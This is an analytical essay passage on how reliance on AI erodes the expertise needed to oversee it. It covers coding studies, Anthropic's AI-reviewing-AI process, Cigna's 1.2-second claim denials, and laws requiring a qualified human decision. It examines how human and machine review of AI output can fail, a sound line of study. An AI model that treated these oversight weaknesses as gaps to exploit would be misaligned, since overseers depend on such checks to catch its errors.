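Shen and Tamkin's trial is evidence about never-skilling, and only over a single session. The quiz came minutes after participants first used a new library, Trio, so it measured learning rather than loss of existing knowledge. The AI group was not slower, so the trial does not show that AI makes people slower or dumber, though many readers treated it as proof of both, as the engineer Sean Goedecke noted in *How does AI impact skill formation?*. Nobody tested whether the participants later became worse reviewers, or whether the AI group caught up after a few weeks with Trio.

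### What Anthropic's engineers said about their own skills

Most of the evidence on experienced engineers is self-reported. Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 of them. Survey respondents reported using Claude in 59% of their work, but more than half said they could fully delegate at most 20% of it.

Some participants described what the study calls a "paradox of supervision", in which using Claude well requires supervising it, but heavy use may erode the coding skills that supervision requires. One person worried more about losing the ability to use AI safely than about losing the ability to work without it. Another said that tracking down a hard bug used to involve reading documents and code that turned out to be irrelevant to the bug but helped them understand how the whole system worked, whereas Claude now went straight to the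 problem.

A security engineer recalled a proposal from Claude that was "really smart in the dangerous way", like one from a talented but inexperienced junior. A senior engineer said they could recognise good answers because they had learned to program "the hard way", and that they would worry more if they were just starting. Bainbridge had the same worry about operators of automated plants who had never run one manually.

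Other engineers disagreed. One said they learned faster because they could test ideas faster. Another agreed that their skills were fading but said they no longer needed them and thought they could get them back. A third objected to the word "rusty" because it implies that coding will one day return to how it was before AI. These replies are reasonable about writing code, since few programmers today manage a computer's memory by hand, but weaker about checking it. An engineer who expects to relearn a skill when they need it first has to notice the need, and the Finnish accountants did not notice until clients complained.

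Staff now took many questions to Claude first. A senior engineer was sad that juniors came to them less often, though the juniors got better answers and learned faster.

The survey was not anonymous, and people with strong views about Claude were more likely to take part. Self-reports about AI can also be badly wrong. In a 2025 trial by the research group METR, experienced developers took 19% longer with AI but believed it had sped them up. Engineers may misjudge a change in their skills just as easily. The survey is also old for this field, because staff were using models from mid-2025 and most still checked nearly everything.

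### The hollow orchestrator

In *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before*, Choudhuri, Butler and colleagues (2026) use the term *hollow orchestrator* for an engineer whose review of AI-written code has become a formality. This engineer keeps the role but can no longer follow the work they approve. Each month AI writes more of the code and the developer approves more of it, but the developer's judgement does not improve.

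Choudhuri and colleagues describe three problems: developers become dependent on AI, unchecked work piles up, and expertise erodes too slowly for anyone to notice. They add that people who hand over the parts of the job they cared about may lose interest in judging the results.

The paper draws on an August 2026 survey of 331 Microsoft developers, but the survey did not measure any of this, and the term comes from the team's earlier work. The team analysed answers to a question about what developers could now do because of AI that they could not do before, a wording that favoured positive answers. In 45% of the answers, developers described doing familiar work faster, and in 36.9% they described work that had been out of reach. One developer feared missing more of the AI's errors as their own knowledge became outdated. The paper's claim that expertise erodes unnoticed relies on the hospital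 study of "intuition rust", which also had weaknesses.

However, about 35% of respondents mentioned understanding or learning things faster, and one said they could start work on an unfamiliar codebase within 30 minutes instead of several days. That person may understand the code less deeply than someone who spent days reading it, but the survey cannot show whether this is so. Researchers could find out by planting errors in AI-written changes and checking whether developers who still write code regularly catch more of them than equally experienced developers who have stopped. Software companies are well placed to do this because they keep a record of every past change and of many bugs that got through review.

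### Expertise as a shared resource

Lovett (2026) argues in *The Tragedy of the Cognitive Commons* that a company that notices its engineers losing skills may have little reason to pay for more practice. Lovett compares a profession's expertise to a common pasture. Every firm hires from the same supply of experts, but the firms that train juniors pay to replenish it. A firm that stops training keeps all the savings and shares the eventual shortage with every other firm.

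Firms used to train experienced engineers without meaning to, because they needed juniors for simple work and juniors learned by doing it. AI could change whether this training is worth the money. As a hypothetical baseline, suppose that training a junior engineer costs a firm $150,000 in wages and senior colleagues' time, and that the junior's work during training is worth $90,000, for a net cost of $60,000. Once trained, the engineer is worth $200,000 more than their salary to whoever employs them. If half of trainees stay, the firm can expect to get back $100,000 per trainee, a net gain of $40,000.

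If AI does the junior's work for almost nothing, the firm pays the full $150,000 for the same expected return of $100,000. It stops hiring juniors, although each one would still bring the industry a net gain of $50,000. Training would be profitable for the firm again only if more than 75% of trainees stayed. The surgical residents Beane studied lost practice for a similar reason, when a robot let the senior surgeon operate without their help.

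Lovett says the argument applies only if three conditions hold together:

- AI does the tasks on which beginners used to learn.
- Beginners cannot easily get the same experience outside a job.
- Firms depend on a shared pool of experts, cannot keep others from drawing on it, and can run it down by no longer training people.

It also assumes that AI will still need human oversight. If AI became fully reliable on its own, the problem would be lost jobs rather than lost expertise.

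Software clearly meets the first condition, and engineers change employers often enough to meet the third. The second is less certain, because anyone with a laptop can practise programming. But even voluntary practice may be changing. In *When the Scaffold Stays On*, Yao (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a site for programming contests and practice, from 2018 to 2025, and looked for more correct first attempts and fewer quick retries, the pattern one would expect if people practised with AI. Practising alone also teaches little about maintaining a large system that hundreds of people have changed over ten years, and reviewers in companies need that knowledge.

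Lovett acknowledges that the depletion of a whole profession is a prediction and "not an observed outcome". If firms stopped hiring juniors in 2023, the shortage of experienced people would appear between about 2030 and 2045. Lovett is less careful about the evidence for individuals, and describes a gap between assisted performance and unaided ability as established wherever researchers have tested for it. The decline reported in the Polish colonoscopy study, one of the two studies cited for this, has other plausible explanations, and later studies in Norway and Japan found no such decline.

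### Fewer jobs for young workers

The main evidence that firms have begun to stop training people is a 2025 payroll study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, which Lovett summarises. The study used records from a company that processes pay for more than 25 million American workers. From October 2022 to September 2025, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 16% in relative terms, while employment of workers aged 35 to 49 in the same occupations grew by more than 8%. In less exposed occupations, employment grew at similar rates for all age groups. The decline was concentrated in occupations where AI mostly replaces people's work instead of assisting it.

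Lovett's argument predicts that pattern, but AI may not be the only cause. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, and technology companies cut back after hiring heavily during the pandemic. The period also starts a month before the release of ChatGPT, when AI could do little of a junior engineer's job. The study adjusted for shocks to individual firms, but this removes only effects that all of a firm's staff share equally, and a hiring freeze mostly hurts people who have yet to find a job. The similar growth across ages in less exposed occupations counts against a general freeze, but not against one concentrated in technology.

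Lovett goes too far in saying that the 16% represents jobs that no longer exist. A relative decline can come from slower hiring, and employers may reverse it. The wider evidence is mixed, as Lovett acknowledges. A Danish study found no effect on workers' earnings or recorded hours in the first two years of generative AI. At the 718 firms Chen and Stratton studied, gains in coding productivity did not fully translate into gains in output or employment.

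Payroll records also don't measure skill. Juniors who keep their jobs may learn less because AI does the work they would have learned from, and Lovett notes that employment figures would still look healthy if this happened. Shen and Tamkin's trial is more relevant to that possibility than any payroll study.

### Whether machines can replace the human reader

None of this would matter much to users if tests and AI reviewers caught errors better than engineers do. The Claude Code team has some evidence that they do. From June to September 2026, the team's number of merged pull requests more than doubled, while the share it had to revert fell by more than 40%. Wang argues that whether a person read the code is a poor guide to what could go wrong with it, and that each kind of error needs the check best suited to catch it.

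Those are good results, but they depend on somebody noticing the errors. The revert rate doesn't include security holes that nobody has found. The total number of reverts may not have fallen either. If merges exactly doubled and the revert rate fell by exactly 40%, the team reverted 20% more changes than before.

AI reviewers may also share the blind spots of the AI that wrote the code. If two reviewers each miss 20% of errors, only 4% get past both when their misses are unrelated, but 20% do when they miss the same ones. In *Claude Reviewing Claude* (2026), the developer paddo points out that every AI reviewer in Anthropic's process is Claude. In paddo's own logs, a second model found a serious bug in 29 of 51 changes that Claude had passed. This is one person's record, and the 51 changes may have been unusually difficult, but it suggests that mixing models helps. Because engineers are a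 different kind of reviewer, they may catch an error that several models miss, even if they catch fewer errors overall.

Review is also meant to spread understanding of the code through the team, as Wang acknowledges. Having machines read the code does not serve that purpose. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports Anthropic's statement that nobody keeps a complete picture of the codebase. Few engineers ever understood all of a large product, but when colleagues reviewed each other's work, at least two people had usually looked at each part.

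### Proofs that a computer can check

Tests try a program on particular inputs, so they can miss an error that appears only on other inputs. *Formal verification* instead proves mathematically that a program has a certain property for every input the proof covers. A small program called a proof checker confirms each step, so nobody has to read the proof or trust whoever wrote it.

Proving mathematically that code has certain properties used to take too much work for most software. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. AI can now write both code and proofs, which could make verification practical for much more software. For the properties they cover, proofs are a better check than any human reader, so a decline in reviewers' skill would do no harm there.

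But a proof guarantees only the property that someone chose to state. Suppose a company wants a program that sorts a list of customers by name, and it gets a proof that the output is always in alphabetical order. A program that deletes every customer and returns an empty list also has that property. The company also needs a proof that the output contains the same customers as the input. The proof checker cannot detect the omission, because the first proof is correct.

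A security proof can be limited in the same way. It might show that a program cannot crash with a memory error, but only for inputs up to a certain size, and without showing that the program gives the right answers. A buyer told only that the program was "proved secure" could easily assume more.

The human task therefore moves from reading code to judging whether the stated properties are the right ones. This is often less work, because a property can be much shorter than the program. One of the Microsoft developers expected most engineering to consist of refining the criteria for success, though only 2.7% of the respondents described setting standards for AI's work. It is not clear whether people can learn to judge properties well without having written software. People think of many useful properties because they have seen programs fail, and someone who has never lost a customer's data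 may not think to ask for a proof that the list is complete.

### A profession without a licence

Engineers cannot insist on making these judgements themselves. In most countries anyone may write software for a living, and usually no law requires a qualified person to approve it. In Abbott's terms, engineers' jurisdiction rests almost entirely on the workplace, where their employer can change it at any time. The Claude Code team breaks no professional rule when it lets a classifier exempt a change from approval.

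This alters the fourth step of the argument, in which the professional goes on signing, because many code changes may soon have no reviewer's signature. Omitting the signature is more honest than having someone sign without reading the code, and it resembles what happened in pharmacy, where factory testing replaced the pharmacist's own checks. But a regulator inspects drug manufacturers, whereas Anthropic itself makes the model that writes the code, the model that reviews it and the classifier that determines whether a person looks at it.

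The team has a rule, "You land it, you own it", which makes engineers answerable for the changes they merge. An engineer whose employer expects dozens of merges a day may be close to a moral crumple zone, because under this rule they take the blame without having had time to check the changes. The term doesn't apply to an engineer who could have read a change and chose not to.

Software has one advantage over medicine, because the people who build AI coding tools are themselves software engineers. The profession's own elite therefore controls the technology, as Freidson's defence of doctors required. Doctors whose hospitals buy software from a vendor have less control over it. But the elite also has to keep practising, and at Anthropic it has left AI to write about 90% of the code for Claude Code.

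Lovett ranks software among the more vulnerable occupations partly because it is lightly regulated, while medicine's rules on supervised practice slow the loss of training. Employers could partly make up for the lack of a licence by testing engineers without AI. Yao's results suggest that such tests can distinguish programmers who used AI to learn from those who used it to avoid practice, even when their AI-assisted work looks the same. Employers can require a test when hiring, but no outside body can require engineers to retake it later in their careers.

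## Laws that require a qualified person to decide

No law required Anthropic to have a person approve code changes, so it could let a classifier choose which ones need approval. Legislators have taken that choice away from some other organisations. Several American states require a clinician to decide before a health insurer refuses to pay for care, Illinois reserves therapy for licensed people, and the EU's AI Act will require trained overseers for AI in high-risk uses. These laws help only if the people they put in charge can tell when the software is wrong.

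### Bulk denials at Cigna

In 2021 Nick van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland, had a blood test that confirmed he was short of vitamin D. A doctor at the insurer Cigna signed a letter refusing to pay the $350 bill on the grounds that the test was "not medically necessary". ProPublica, which investigated with The Capitol Forum, reported in 2023 that the Cigna doctor had denied about 60,000 claims in one month.

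Cigna used a system called PxDx ("procedure to diagnosis") to check whether a patient's diagnosis was one for which Cigna considered the test or treatment necessary. If it was, the system paid the claim automatically. The rest went to a company doctor, because many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds. Former Cigna doctors said they signed these denials in batches without opening the patient's file, and one said that 50 took about ten seconds. Company records showed that doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

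That adds up to about 100 hours of doctors' time. At five minutes per claim, the same work would have taken 25,000 hours, or more than 70 doctors working full time for the two months. Processing a denial in the usual way could cost a few hundred dollars, so before PxDx made denials cheap, Cigna often paid small claims rather than review them. In 2014 Cigna estimated that adding one nerve test to the list would produce 17,800 more denials a year and save about $2.4 million.

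Cigna (2023) replied that the media had misrepresented a process for speeding up payments. In a longer statement, it said that PxDx covered only about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, approved 94% of claims automatically, and used no algorithms or AI. The review took place after treatment, so it did not stop anyone from receiving care, and doctors could resubmit a claim with a corrected code. Cigna also said that most patients paid nothing extra after a denial.

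These points limit the likely harm, but they do not show that doctors reviewed the denials properly. Matching codes may be sensible for cheap, routine tests, but the patient received the result as a doctor's medical judgement. There is no public figure for how many denials were wrong. Cigna expected only 5% of people to appeal, which would leave about 285,000 of the 300,000 denials unappealed. When van Terheyden appealed, another Cigna doctor upheld the denial. An outside reviewer overturned it seven months after the test.

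Cigna's reviewers were licensed doctors, and nothing in the reporting suggests that they had lost their medical skills. Oversight capacity also depends on time and information, which they lacked, so retraining them would have changed little. Cigna also sent them monthly scorecards showing how fast they cleared PxDx cases.

### What the insurance laws require

Patients sued Cigna in California in 2023. Cigna argued that PxDx met its obligations because its doctors made the final decision. Judge Dale Drozd of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected this argument in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). He found that Cigna could not interpret a promise of review by a medical director as letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He added that doctors could not even oversee the algorithm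 if they really spent 1.2 seconds on each request.

The judge ruled only on whether the case could continue, not on whether the allegations were true. He dismissed some claims, as Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) explains, and three of the six plaintiffs could not challenge PxDx because Cigna's evidence showed that PxDx had not processed their bills. By August 2026 two named plaintiffs remained and the trial was due to start in November 2027, according to the parties' *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026).

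The judge relied on an existing California rule that only a licensed clinician, competent in the medical issue, may refuse care as unnecessary. *California SB 1120* (2024) added to that rule. It bars software from denying, delaying or changing care on grounds of medical necessity, and requires the clinician who decides to consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's history and individual circumstances. The law covers AI, algorithms and any "other software tool", so an insurer cannot avoid it by arguing that its system is too simple to count as AI.

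A doctor who never opens the file clearly breaks this rule, but one who skims it for thirty seconds may still comply, because the law sets no minimum review time.

Doctors campaigned for these laws. The California Medical Association sponsored SB 1120, and insurers' associations opposed it unless legislators removed the requirement for a clinician's final approval, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1120* (2024). In *Physicians Celebrate New Law to Regulate Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare, Medical Claims* (2025), the Arizona Medical Association takes credit for introducing a similar bill in its state. In Abbott's terms, doctors were defending their jurisdiction over decisions about medical need. They also had a financial interest, since insurers' denials can leave doctors unpaid, but that does not make the patients' complaints less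 valid.

The text passed by the Arizona Legislature requires a medical director to review each denial individually and use independent medical judgement. An earlier version, as summarised by the Arizona House of Representatives, made it unprofessional conduct to deny a claim without individual review. The House's summary of the signed law, which took effect in July 2026, does not list that provision. Dropping it protects doctors from blame for a workload that their employer sets, but also removes a strong reason for them to refuse that workload.

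Some states require less. Nebraska forbids insurers to use AI output as the "sole basis" for finding that care is unnecessary, according to the Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026). An insurer could argue that a doctor's quick approval counts as a second basis. RISE Health's *AI health insurance laws* (2026) lists seven more states that passed laws in 2026. Georgia's law requires a licensed provider to review and approve each denial, Colorado's requires periodic accuracy audits, and Washington's requires annual reports on denials made with AI. A regulator can use these reports to spot a sudden rise in denials, but someone still has to read the files to learn whether the denials were right.

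These laws mostly cover state-regulated insurance. Medicare Advantage, the private alternative to public insurance for older Americans, follows federal rules that also require a clinician to review denials. KFF Health News reports that a December 2025 order by President Trump seeks to override most state regulation of AI, so the state laws may face a federal challenge.

### Therapy in Illinois

The insurance laws let software do most of the work but require a clinician to make the final decision. Illinois went further in August 2025 with the Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, which reserves therapy for licensed professionals. Companies may not offer AI therapy to people in the state, and therapists may not let AI make therapeutic decisions, hold therapeutic conversations with clients or detect clients' emotions.

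The Illinois law lets therapists use AI for administrative work such as scheduling and billing. They may also use it to help keep notes, but they need the client's written consent if it records or transcribes a session. AI may draft a treatment plan if the therapist reviews and approves it, which is the same kind of check the insurance laws rely on. The Illinois law exempts religious counselling, peer support and self-help material that does not claim to be therapy.

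The Illinois chapter of the National Association of Social Workers lobbied for the law. Its members had a professional interest in keeping chatbots out of their work, but they also had a reasonable safety argument, because a chatbot can give dangerous advice to someone in crisis and has no licence that a regulator could revoke.

The state's licensing department investigates complaints and can impose fines of up to $10,000 per violation. The first visible effects came from companies acting on their own, such as the maker of Ash, an AI therapy app, which blocked new users in Illinois. Some other companies waited for clearer guidance. People can still discuss their problems with general chatbots not marketed as therapy, so the law may push some people towards products with less clinical testing.

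The ban may also keep useful treatment from people who cannot find or afford a therapist. Heinz, Jacobson and colleagues (2025) tested Therabot, a therapy chatbot, in a randomised trial with 210 adults. Users' symptoms of depression and anxiety improved more than those of people on a waiting list. But staff monitored the conversations for safety, and the trial did not compare the chatbot with a human therapist. The trial is therefore better evidence for supervised use than for an app with no clinician involved.

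The Illinois law may keep therapists' skills from eroding, though legislators did not write it for that purpose. Therapists who must hold the conversations themselves keep practising the skill they would need to judge an AI's suggestions, whereas an insurer's doctor who approves software denials all day gets much less practice in assessing patients. The drawback is that patients forgo whatever AI therapy could offer.

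### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, lets AI do most of the work and regulates how people supervise it. Its oversight rules apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, score people's credit or help public authorities decide who receives benefits.

Article 14 is mainly a duty on the companies that build these systems. They must design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate for the system, an overseer must be able to:

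- understand what it can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse that output
- stop the system safely.

When a system identifies someone remotely from their face or other physical traits, two competent people must generally confirm the match before anyone acts on it.

Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. The organisation must also follow the maker's instructions, monitor how the system works and report serious problems. An organisation that breaks these rules risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small companies.

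This division of duties addresses a problem that hospitals had with Epic's sepsis model, where the supplier, the hospital and the nurse each controlled a different part of the system. A nurse cannot meet Article 14 by paying closer attention if the software hides the information she needs, and a good interface does not help if her employer gives her no time to use it. General words such as "effectively" and "necessary" weaken both articles, and neither sets a minimum share of errors that the person overseeing the system must catch.

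None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment agreed that year postponed them to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses that the Act lists directly, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices. Most systems already on the market before those dates will be exempt unless their makers significantly change the design. Software that has become infrastructure by 2027 could therefore stay outside the rules for years.

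The Act also leaves out much of the work in which professionals now rely on AI. Its high-risk list includes systems that help judges research and interpret the law, but not the tools that private lawyers use to draft briefs or ordinary auditing and programming tools. A European version of PxDx might not be covered either, because the Act's definition of AI excludes software that only follows rules written by people.

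### Green's objection

Ben Green argued in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that such rules can make things worse. He examined 41 policies from several countries and found three approaches. Some restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, some stress that officials may overrule it, and some require human involvement to be "meaningful".

Green first objects that people mostly cannot do what these policies require. In the experiments he reviewed, people often followed bad advice, overrode good advice and failed to judge which was which. His second objection is that requiring oversight that does not work makes a flawed algorithm look safe, which lets officials adopt a system they would otherwise have had to defend. When the system fails, the person who was supposed to be watching it may take the blame.

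PxDx fits the second objection well, although Cigna is a private company and Green wrote about governments. State law required a doctor's review, and Cigna met the requirement by having a doctor sign the denial. The signature made the denial look like a considered medical opinion. Without a doctor's name on the letter, patients might have seen more easily that software had matched two codes, and more of them might have appealed.

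The first objection has broad but uneven support. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) discusses a pooled analysis of 106 experiments in which people working with AI often did worse than the better of the two alone. Results varied enormously between experiments, and most used simpler systems than today's. The comparison is also stricter than the one a regulator needs. Suppose software gets 80% of cases right, a person gets 90% right, and the two together get 85% right. The pair does worse than the person alone, but it still makes a quarter fewer errors than the software alone.

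Some people catch errors in realistic conditions. Law students reviewing default judgments caught most defects, while the hurried court staff doing the actual job let the serious ones through. Green's evidence is therefore good reason to doubt that naming an overseer is enough, but it does not show that oversight must fail.

Green proposes reversing the burden of proof. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to show that using one is appropriate and produce evidence that its overseers can do what it expects of them. The public could then review and approve the plan. This process would have exposed the problem with a 1.2-second review before any took place, but it would slow the adoption of systems that work well.

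### Conditions for oversight that works

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) respond to this kind of criticism in *Keeping an Eye on AI*. The 20 researchers accept that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, and they set out five conditions for effective oversight, three for noticing a problem and two for acting on it. The table applies these conditions to Cigna's doctors, based on ProPublica's reporting.

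| Condition | Cigna's doctors |
|---|---|
| The relevant information is available | No, they did not see patients' records |
| The overseer can notice signs of an error | No, not in 1.2 seconds |
| The overseer can interpret those signs | Probably, as licensed doctors |
| The overseer has the skill, authority and willingness to act | Partly, but Cigna tracked their speed |
| Intervening is practical | No, opening every file would have taken thousands of hours |

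A law that requires only a qualified reviewer mainly addresses the third condition, which Cigna probably already met. SB 1120 also addresses the first by requiring the reviewer to consider the patient's history. Articles 14 and 26 touch on all five conditions, at least in their wording.

Gaube and colleagues also argue that one person watching individual decisions is rarely enough. They want other people to look for patterns across many cases and to check that the organisation follows the law. In insurance, a second team might notice that PxDx kept rejecting the same test for patients who needed it, a pattern no doctor could see from one claim.

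The researchers applied their framework to hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring example, it showed that two people shared responsibility so loosely that each might leave the job to the other, a small case of accountability diffusion. But they used the framework only to describe systems and did not measure whether overseers caught more errors afterwards. Their paper provides a useful list of what to check, but it does not show how often real workplaces can meet all five conditions at a price they will pay.

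### Whether the laws protect skill

None of these laws explicitly requires overseers to maintain or prove their ability to do the work without the software. SB 1120 requires a licensed clinician who is "competent" in the medical issue. Iowa's 2026 law requires that the patient's doctor, but not the patient, receive a written statement of the reviewer's qualifications, according to the National Law Review. Such a statement records the reviewer's training but doesn't show their current skill.

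Article 26 of the EU AI Act comes closest to requiring overseers to keep their skills, because an overseer who has lost the necessary competence no longer meets its standard. A regulator could use it against a hospital whose radiologists can no longer read scans unaided. But the article does not require the hospital to test them, so the hospital might discover the loss only after an accident. Article 14 requires a design that helps people stay aware of automation bias, but people who are aware of it can still be out of practice.

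Other professions offer few models for rules that make people maintain their skills. American airline pilots must practise some emergencies by hand in a simulator. But courts that require certificates for AI-assisted filings ask lawyers to vouch for the document, not to show that they can still do the research.

Gaube and colleagues warn that using AI may destroy the expertise needed to oversee it, and call for deliberate spending to maintain that expertise. Legislators have little evidence on how much people must do to keep their skills. Margondai and colleagues consider the question open, citing the disputed Polish colonoscopy study on one side and, on the other, reviews of 79 and 54 classroom studies in which calculators improved students' mathematical skills. A law that required frequent tests without AI could waste a lot of clinicians' time if their skills turned out to decline only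 slightly.

A regulator could start with a trial at one insurer, adding 100 wrongly denied claims to the reviewers' normal queue, along with some correct denials to see whether reviewers reversed everything. If reviewers caught 60 of the 100, their true catch rate would probably lie between 50% and 69%. They could then review a similar set with full patient records and unlimited time. Reviewers who did well only on the second set would need smaller workloads or better information. If they did badly on both, the regulator could compare them with equally experienced doctors who still assess claims without software, to find out whether lost practice was the reason.
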